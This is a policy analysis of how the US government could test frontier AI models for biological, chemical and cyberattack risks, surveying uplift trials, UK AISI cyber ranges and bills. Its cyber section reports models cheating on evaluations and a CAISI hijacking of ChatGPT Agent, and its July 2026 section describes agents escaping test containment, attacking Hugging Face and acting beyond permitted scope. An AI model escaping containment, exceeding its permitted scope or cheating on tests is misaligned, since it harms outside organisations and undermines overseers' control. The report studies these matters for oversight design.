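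The models in the trial included o3, which had outscored the virologists, and Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had tightened its protections. The same generation of models therefore looked alarming in written tests but only modestly useful in a laboratory. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. This is compatible with the result from Hong and colleagues, since writing a plan doesn't require laboratory work.

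### What a policy built on uplift has to decide

The trial by Hong and colleagues would not trigger a law that required extra safeguards whenever a trial proved that a model gave uplift, but it would trigger one that required them unless a trial ruled out a doubling of success, because the interval runs up to 2.62. A policy based on uplift therefore has to specify whether safeguards apply when the evidence is inconclusive, and how much uplift is too much. Hong and colleagues note that specialists have reached no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for a beginner.

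Trials like this are also slow. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had moved on to newer models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case. Developers are unlikely to delay a release for an eight-week laboratory trial and months of analysis, so pre-deployment testing will have to rely on benchmarks and expert scoring, with an occasional trial to check how well those methods predict what people can do. Guerra similarly wrote in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that testing the whole path to an attack is very hard, so testers rely on "snapshots".

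Anthropic has restricted access to some biological capabilities without waiting for proof of uplift. In August 2026, as Axios reported, it said that protein design and other research biology capabilities were not available for general access in its most capable model. It warned that "without robust safety measures" such capabilities could help people develop biological weapons. Anthropic later disclosed five cases in which users had hidden their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. The restriction is a precaution and the five cases are evidence of demand, but neither measures how much better anyone would do with the model. Anthropic also sets its own thresholds. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a rare outside check on such judgements, though the Frontier Model Forum, an industry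 body, helped to fund it and had a seat on its advisory board, without authority over the design.

Sceptics doubt that a lack of skill is what holds attackers back. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the publication that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use them.

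This is a good argument against treating every gain in skill as an equal gain in risk, but it is less reassuring about the few people who do have the motive. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, tried repeatedly to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed. Mouton and colleagues blame the cult's poor understanding of the bacterium it was using, so help with the science could matter a lot to a group like that.

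### What the authors want government to test

In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues from RAND and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked governments to decide first which biological risks deserve most attention and what would count as adequate testing. They pointed to work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers and OpenAI were assessing how well GPT-4o helped people with standard laboratory tasks, but thought much more was needed.

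Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins centre has since offered an answer to the first question. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, she says CAISI should put pandemic-level risks first. It would start from the outcomes it most wants to prevent, identify the capabilities that could lead to them, and only then write tests. She opposes running dozens of evaluations for every sort of biological harm, which is largely what companies already do, because they would be hard to sustain and could draw attention to lesser dangers. Her approach seems right for a small office, though CAISI could pick the wrong capabilities and have no other tests to fall back on.

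Both Hopkins and the CSIS authors want the government to test chatbots and also some biological design tools, which are specialised models that work with genetic sequences or proteins instead of text. Chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while design tools might eventually help an expert make a worse one. Evo 2, a design tool released in February 2025 by the non-profit Arc Institute with Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia, can propose new genetic sequences. Its developers left data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data.

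That precaution may not last. The developers of the first Evo model had done the same, but within weeks of its release other scientists had retrained it on data from a harmless family of human viruses. Most biological models have no safeguards at all. Adamson and Allen cite a survey of 370 that found them in fewer than 3 per cent. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing safeguards from general open-weight models was trivial and cheap, and that these models' capabilities were comparable to those of frontier models. Testing an open model only as released will therefore underestimate what it can do once modified.

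These tools are still limited, but they have been improving. In March 2025 the National Academies judged that existing tools could not design self-replicating pathogens, according to CSIS. In September 2025 scientists announced that they had used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and many of the viruses they built were viable, according to an interview by the podcast 80,000 Hours. Designing such a virus is far from designing one that could start a pandemic in humans, but the result suggests that tests of these tools will need frequent revision.

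Proposals differ on how to choose which tools to test. Adamson and Allen would test only the most powerful, judged roughly by the computation used to train a tool and the size of its training data. Hopkins would also consider the type of biological data, how general the tool is and how easily it works with other models. Her criteria are harder to administer but more likely to identify the tools that need testing. Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, less than 1/400 of the licensing threshold that Fist and colleagues proposed in 2023, so a rule designed for chatbots would not cover it.

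CAISI's remit may also not cover many of the important biological tools, because it is the government's contact point for commercial AI, and universities and non-profits make many of these tools. Adamson and Allen want a wider definition of "commercial" that includes these tools, and more money for CAISI and NIST. They suggest that CAISI draw on the TRAINS Taskforce and on partner institutes abroad.

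Testing chatbots and biological design tools separately may soon make little sense. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes agents that could increasingly coordinate several biological tools, for tasks ranging from planning an experiment to running automated laboratory equipment. Such an agent could let someone use the tools without having to learn them. CAISI would then need to test the combination, since a chatbot and a design tool could each look acceptable alone.

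### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons get very little separate treatment. CAISI's remit includes them, but the trials by RAND and by Hong and colleagues, like the CSIS and Johns Hopkins recommendations, were about biology. Ackerman and colleagues covered only bacteria. Brent and McKelvey used the Norwegian bomber's work with chemicals to make a point about viruses.

Results from biological tests do not carry over easily to chemical weapons. A chemical agent doesn't spread from person to person, so the harm depends on how much of it an attacker can make and deliver. A useful test would focus on the obstacles to production and delivery, which a virology benchmark does not measure. Toxins such as ricin fall between the two fields, since they come from living things but do not reproduce. If CAISI followed Hopkins and put pandemics first, chemical weapons would probably fall further down its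 list of priorities. That may be the right order for preventing the largest disasters, but the think tanks have not explicitly argued for it, and they have given CAISI little guidance if it disagrees.

### Secret tests and outside checks

Biological test questions, like nuclear ones, can reveal sensitive information if they are published. Publishing the results can also be hazardous. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model they tested because it refused so few requests that publicising its performance might have led people with harmful aims to choose it.

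Secrecy also allows more realistic tests. Many benchmarks replace traditional weapons agents with safer organisms. Ackerman and colleagues warn that this may misrepresent a model's abilities, because there is less public information about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens than with safer ones, but more about their history as weapons. Government specialists working in secret could ask about the real agents.

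The objection is that outsiders then have to take the result on trust. Walsh complained that Mouton and colleagues did not name the chatbots they tested, but their study was otherwise quite open. They used no classified information and published the number of teams, the scoring method and the scores, so readers can tell that their null result was weak. If a government office had reported only that it found "no significant uplift", outsiders could not have known whether it had tested twelve teams or twelve hundred. Officials might also use an alarming result to justify restricting a model without showing that the test was any good.

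Most of the information outsiders need to judge a test is not dangerous to publish. CAISI could release the test's design, the number of people in each group, how experts scored the answers and the margin of error, while keeping the prompts and responses secret. Hong and colleagues published all of this and more, after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national-security experts considered the risks and authorised publication. If the design is classified, reviewers with security clearances but no stake in the result could check it, although the public would still have to trust them.

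## Testing for cyberattack capability

A hacking test can resemble a real attack much more closely than a biological test can. A tester can build a private computer network, tell a model to break into it and see whether it succeeds. Results usually come within hours or days, rather than the months a laboratory trial takes.

### Isolated challenges and complete attacks

The simplest tests are modelled on "capture the flag" hacking competitions. The tester hides a piece of data in a vulnerable system, and the model has to find and exploit the weakness to retrieve the data. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, has 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level tasks. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed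 them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI also builds "ranges", simulated networks in which a model gets a goal and has to complete the whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

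The results of cyberattack tests are easier to verify than those of biology tests, where specialists have to judge whether a plan would work. A computer can often check whether a model has found and exploited a flaw, as Withers (2025) points out in *Tipping the Scales*, a CNAS report that gives only his own views. Developers can use the same check to reward a model during training, so hacking is also one of the easier skills to improve.

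A model can pass an automatically checked test by cheating. CNAS cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, which found that cheating played a part in at least one in six of models' successes on METR's hardest tasks.

A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success. Withers describes how Google researchers raised models' scores on one test of finding software flaws 20-fold by giving them standard coding tools and a way to explore and correct themselves. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, it had only six days and concluded that substantial room for improvement remained. A low score may therefore mean only that the tester ran out of time, which matters for any rule that sets a deadline for government testing.

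### What the British tests found

CAISI publishes little, so the best public evidence comes from AISI. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May 2026 results, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts for December 2026.

| Published | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
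| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range six times, up from three. That improvement alone could easily be chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, which the earlier version could not.

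The two versions of Mythos also show how a pre-deployment test can underestimate a model if the tester gets a weaker version. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some of the early published tests used a weaker version than the one Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. Some observers therefore concluded that Mythos was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. A testing agreement has to specify which version the tester gets and what happens if the developer improves the model afterwards.

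AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

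AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker to find, and its defences were stronger, so the models had to do their own security research and build or repair their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 per successful run, while GPT-6 Astra took almost 43 hours and cost $429.

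A private evaluator also measured the advance, so this evidence does not show that only a government could have done so. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own safety policy. AISI mainly added a public account by an evaluator with no product to sell.

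Government testers can also find faults that the developer has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI first thought attackers could not use them, but then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent and got past the product's protections about half the time. The test concerned the product's security, not how dangerous its model was, but it is good evidence that CAISI had people who could do this work.

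### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones had no human defenders or defensive software, and the test didn't penalize models for setting off alarms. Models also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

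Zero Energy closed only part of that gap. It ran automated protective software on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features, which did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most organisations depend on. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range, warning that the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

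Some of the omissions make the test harder than real life. Old, forgotten systems and careless users give attackers openings that Zero Energy lacked, and Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The largest omission is probably a security team, which would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour attack.

Another limit of AISI's ranges is that they show only what a model can do without human help. AISI did not test uplift, meaning how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. A skilled criminal might gain little from a model that can do what he already can, but he might gain a great deal from running a hundred copies of it. Withers wants testers to compare models with human hackers, existing tools and foreign models, including on cost and time, so that officials can see what a new model adds.

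### Attack, defence and what Withers asks for

Nearly every model capability that helps an attacker also helps a defender, who can use the same search for exploitable flaws to repair them. Withers accepts that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, because it lets them watch large networks and respond quickly, but he gives three reasons why this could change.

1. The most capable models cost a lot to run. A defender has to protect a whole network, while an attacker can spend the same money on one part of it.
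2. A sophisticated attack used to take months of human planning, which is one reason why hacking played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A model that could run the whole attack would let a government time it to support a military operation.
3. Models are unreliable. A defender whose software makes a mistake may shut down his own business, but an attacker can often just try again.

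The second argument looks stronger than it did. In September 2025 Withers called a fully autonomous hacker "speculative", but by December 2026 two models had completed an attack on a hardened network, though the network had no defenders. The evidence on cost is mixed. AISI found that models kept doing better on The Last Ones as it gave them more computing power, which favours whoever can concentrate spending on one target. But at $168 a run, a small company could afford to have a model attack its own network before a criminal does.

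Withers writes that he gave more space to the dangers because they would be so serious, not necessarily because the evidence for them was stronger. Another study, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict and finds the field too varied for one overall answer. That seems right, so officials can't tell from a high score on a hacking test alone whether releasing a model would make the country less safe.

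Withers asks more of government here than in the paper he wrote with Egan and Michaels two months later. He wants Congress to establish CAISI in law, with stable funding, and to give a government body the right to carry out or compel evaluations of frontier models. His proposal would make testing mandatory without giving government the power to block a release. The joint paper treated mandatory testing only as a fallback, and it dropped the computing threshold that Withers would keep as a first filter.

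Besides testing, Withers asks for more secure software, research on tools for defenders, better enforcement of export controls on AI chips, and clearer rules on when a developer is liable for a cyberattack. Most of these measures would be useful even if the tests proved poor.

### Early access and the scramble over Mythos

Early access to a model lets testers measure the danger of cyberattacks, and it also lets defenders find and repair flaws in important software before attackers get a similar model. Withers proposed this kind of phased release in 2025, and Anthropic carried one out in April 2026. The company judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits.

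Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Extra spending may explain some of the increase, since a weaker model with the same budget might also have found many of the flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was less clear.

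Defenders have little time to fix vulnerabilities. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking at the time of the tests, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A phased release therefore gives defenders perhaps half a year before anyone can download a comparable model. Large software companies can do a lot in that time, but a hospital with old equipment may not even install fixes others have made.

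Withers asked whether stronger models find every flaw that weaker ones do, which affects how useful this head start is. If they do, defenders with the best model can stay ahead of everyone else, but if they miss some flaws, an adversary with an older model may still find one the defenders missed. He wants evaluations to measure this, which is a better use of a government test than another ranking of the leading models.

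The US government was not ready to use the head start. Officials hurriedly assembled a task force, but weeks after the announcement CISA, the cyber-defence agency that helps protect federal networks, still had no access to Mythos, while the private organisations in Project Glasswing could use it to repair their systems.

In 2025, CNAS authors had to persuade officials that a model might one day be dangerous enough to need government attention. After Mythos, the practical questions were who should get such a model first and whether a private company should decide. The June executive order addressed measurement by calling for a classified cyber benchmark. But an agreement that lets CAISI test a model does not by itself let CISA use it for defence, and the think tanks' testing proposals cover access for testing much more than access for defence.

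Safeguards that block questions about cyberattacks sometimes also block the victims trying to investigate them. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, points to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its security team ran into the safety controls on commercial AI services while investigating the break-in.

### The July 2026 incident

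Two models escaped from OpenAI's hacking test and attacked Hugging Face because they had inferred that the test's answers were stored there. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that hundreds of agents coordinated the attack through unauthorised message boards. The damage was limited to some internal data and login credentials.

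Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan responded on 27 July in the CNAS commentary that called the incident a warning shot. They were most concerned that the models had acted against their operator's intentions, and that OpenAI apparently didn't know for about a week, until Hugging Face described the attack publicly. They recommend four things:

- more research on making models do what people intend, with assurances that companies can cooperate on it without breaking antitrust law
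- federal oversight of powerful models that companies use internally, since one of the two models was unreleased
- mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including those that stay inside a company
- more money for CAISI, so that it can assess what companies report

Only the last of these is mainly about the government's capacity to test, and the incident supports it least directly. A government test of hacking ability would probably not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was already running such a test and its isolation and monitoring failed. Rules on internal models and incident reporting address those failures more directly, though an office that receives the reports needs people who can understand them.

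The incident at OpenAI also shows that testing carries risk. CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed in summer 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tasks.

Government testers have had the same problem. On 28 July, the day after the commentary appeared, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. AISI is among the best-funded government testers, so it would be unwise to assume that CAISI, with far less money, would do better.

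However, stopping government tests would not remove the danger, because developers would go on testing and using the same models. Outside testers can also look for the behaviour that caused the July incident. AISI did this before GPT-6 Astra's public release, in a simulation that drew on earlier incidents. The model attacked software outside the permitted scope of a security test in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Even so, the test is a stronger argument for government testing than the July incident, because it revealed a dangerous tendency without harming anyone.

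Such tests need containment that still works when somebody makes a mistake. The setup error in Zero Energy gave two very capable hacking models more access than AISI had planned, but AISI had disconnected the range from the internet. A model without internet access may score lower than it would in an attacker's hands, and AISI had allowed access in other tests to find out what models could really do. For the most capable models, disconnection still seems justified, at least until testers can show that they would notice an escape within minutes.

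## Testing rules that stop short of a licence

American developers have so far given the government their unreleased models voluntarily. Several proposals would put more pressure on them, from requiring them to report test results to requiring them to pass a review before release. Supporters usually say this isn't licensing, which is true of most of the designs but doubtful for the strictest one.

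### Reporting results without handing over the model

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing the largest models. The order (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some control over industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, their measures against theft, and how their models performed in red-team tests. NIST was supposed to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report, and the reporting duty did not require any company to let officials test its models.

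The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's biological design tool, was trained with about 20 times that many, although the duty applied to "companies" and the institute is a non-profit. Bills in Congress have covered such tools less well. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) included models designed for biology, but only above 10^26 operations, 50 times what Evo 2 used.

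President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Congress had never written the order's duty into law, so the revocation ended that duty without a vote.

### Voluntary review, with a mandate in reserve

In November 2025 Egan and colleagues at CNAS advised the government to rely on voluntary testing but to prepare a mandate in case it failed. This is sensible advice for an office that is still learning how to test, but officials would need to decide beforehand what counts as failure. An outright refusal is easy to recognise, but a developer that submits a weaker version of its model, or gives the testers only a few days, has technically cooperated. A lasting mandate would also need an act of Congress, which is hard to get quickly, so keeping a mandate in reserve means having a law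 passed in advance that takes effect when a specified event occurs.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, kept testing voluntary. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. Charlie Bullock wrote in Lawfare that, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, some senior officials had considered a mandatory scheme like the Food and Drug Administration's. The final order asked for up to 30 days with a model, down from 90, according to R&D World (2026).

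The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with three steps.

1. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that standard.
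3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release such as Project Glasswing, and the public release might follow much later. This could spare CISA another wait like the one it had for Mythos. The order also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse under the Treasury would coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The order goes further on access for defenders than the think tanks' testing proposals did.

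The order's testing provisions are narrow. Its benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was very good at helping to design a pathogen would not be "covered" unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI does not appear in the text. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to design the process, and they only had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials cannot use the order to hold up a release. The order does not bind Congress, and the president can replace it at any time.

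The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set all this up. The White House finalised the framework that month but gave the details only to the companies taking part. These included Meta, which had not signed a testing agreement with CAISI in June. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected that the public can't judge the benchmarks or find out who helped to shape the framework. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, but there is much less reason to keep the procedure secret. The government could publish how long reviews take and which version of a model the developer submits without revealing the benchmark's questions.

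### Federal contracts as leverage

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged the administration to require security reviews of AI models before public release, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. The reviews would check whether a model could assist with cyberattacks or weapons development. Developers would have to pass them to stay eligible for federal contracts, which would put pressure on developers without the threat of fines.

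This design is attractive because the government can set terms for its own purchases more easily than it can regulate an industry. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) sketched a similar scheme for protecting models from theft and misuse. The White House budget office could create it through purchasing rules, whereas a general mandate would need a new law. They rated the scheme "medium" on security, likely compliance and limiting the burden on industry. Its main weakness is that developers can opt out. Companies with no government business lose nothing by doing so, and some others will give up that business if the conditions are too strict.

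Requiring models to pass a test is also difficult because officials would need a pass mark, and there is no agreed one for uplift. A company's lawyers would have good reason to challenge any mark officials chose, since its whole federal business would be at stake. OpenAI has suggested a milder condition, under which federal agencies could use only frontier models that had gone through a recognised safety evaluation. Officials can check whether an evaluation took place without setting a pass mark.

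### Private auditors with a government licence

The FRONTIER Act would give much of the checking to private organisations. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after publishing the 269-page draft it came from, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts. That draft, the Great American AI Act, would also have established CAISI in law and stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft's penalties ran up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

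The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place different duties on two sizes of developer. A "large" developer has had revenues of more than $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow the plan, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. For these companies, an independent verification organisation (IVO) would also judge whether the plan and the safeguards were good enough, which matters because a company can comply fully with a weak plan.

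Under this bill, the government would license the auditor, not the model. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would approve an IVO only if it was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate assessment plan. The IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This gives an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing, but also a reason to recommend more fixes than a model needs, because each recommendation protects its licence.

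The standard that IVOs would apply is vague. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree about whether the same safeguards are acceptable, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic.

The bill defines catastrophic risk more precisely, as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", so the bill contains a rough version of the uplift test. But this version depends only on whether the information is public, not on what people can do with it. If a model turned scattered public facts into a usable plan, its developer might argue that every fact was already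 on the internet.

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose one trained with more than 10^26 operations, which leaves out specialised tools such as Evo 2. The under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. Fist and colleagues wanted their 2023 threshold revised regularly to keep up with better algorithms, but under the FRONTIER Act any revision would exempt more models.

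A July 2026 bill text published on a senator's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) uses capability rather than computation to define which models it covers. It applies to any model that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be modified" to do so, which would include an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody could remove. But a developer can't be sure whether the rule applies until somebody has tested the model. The June executive order's capability threshold creates the same difficulty, so the order lets developers ask whether their model is covered.

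Private auditors are weakest where testing involves secret material. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, who favours mandatory government reviews, argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, MeriTalk reported. The government could clear some auditors. Very few companies would be "very large", so each IVO would also depend on a handful of clients, and the bill's conflict-of-interest rules would have to address that.

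### Compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the executive order. The plan would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess the model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk, and recommend improvements, but it could not block the release. The developer would decide what to do, and would have to publish the findings and its own response. Withers had proposed much the same balance for CNAS in 2025.

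Congress would set a deadline for CAISI. If the office missed it for any reason, such as a lack of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI would benefit from this design because it would keep the final decision on release, and a single federal rule would replace state laws on the same risks. That benefit is a reason to examine the details carefully, though it does not make the design a bad one.

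In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) goes through the blueprint provision by provision. Her central objection is that the evaluation would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. If CAISI were slow, developers would not be delayed, but their models would not be tested in time.

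R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. At that rate, they would release about 37 models a year, and if each evaluation took 30 days, CAISI would have about three under way at any time. By May 2026 it had completed a little over 40 evaluations in total. The real number of compulsory tests would be lower, because OpenAI would exempt smaller updates, but CAISI wasn't hiring in September 2026 and would probably still miss a lot of deadlines.

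OpenAI answers part of this objection by proposing that the mandate start only once CAISI has enough expertise and staff. But somebody has to decide when that is, and a Congress that never funded the office would never have to impose the mandate. The CNAS plan would instead make testing compulsory if voluntary testing failed. Cooperation could easily break down while CAISI was still short of staff, and then the CNAS plan would give the office a job it could not do, while OpenAI's would leave it with no power to demand the models.

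Khan also worries that Congress would override state laws before the federal system worked. Congress can override them in a day, but methods for testing some of the risks in the blueprint do not exist yet. California's SB 53 is already in force, so developers would have fewer obligations in the meantime than they have now. Congress could avoid this by delaying the override until CAISI was ready.

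A test can affect what a developer does even if the tester cannot block a release. If a company has to publish a warning and its reasons for ignoring it, customers and the lawyers of anyone the model later harms can read both. Khan rightly points out that the blueprint treats liability as a single principle and does not specify how it would work. Without that detail, publication might embarrass a company but cost it little.

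The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put the testing programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories have nuclear expertise. Developers could not deploy an advanced model without taking part, and those who tried would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The offence is refusing to take part, so the bill is a fairly pure example of mandatory testing.

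### A review that the developer has to satisfy

The American AI Security Act would require the most of developers. Its sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, announced it in September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November, and it went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations and the NSA would do the reviews. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again after any substantial modification.

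The review would cover serious cyber threats and any help a model gives with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Neither MeriTalk's description nor the one in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* mentions nuclear weapons, which is odd because government knowledge is hardest to replace on that subject. The NSA, which would do the testing, knows a great deal about hacking but would probably have to borrow biologists, perhaps through the TRAINS Taskforce.

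The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. After that, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the government did not finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

### What other industries' rules suggest

Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. Their focus was keeping models secure rather than testing what they can do, so their findings apply only partly here. They found that a system needs four things to work: a body with the authority and skill to run it, clear requirements, a way of checking compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for those who don't comply. When any of these was weak, fewer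 companies met the standards.

Each design has a weakness. The June executive order relies on a capable agency, but it requires nothing of a developer whose model does badly and sets no penalty for one that declines testing. OpenAI's blueprint clearly requires testing, but CAISI can't yet do it on the scale needed. The FRONTIER Act has the most elaborate system of checks, but the standard the checkers would apply is unclear. The American AI Security Act has real enforcement, because a developer that ignores the NSA cannot lawfully release its model, but a developer would learn what it had to do only when the NSA's recommendations arrived.

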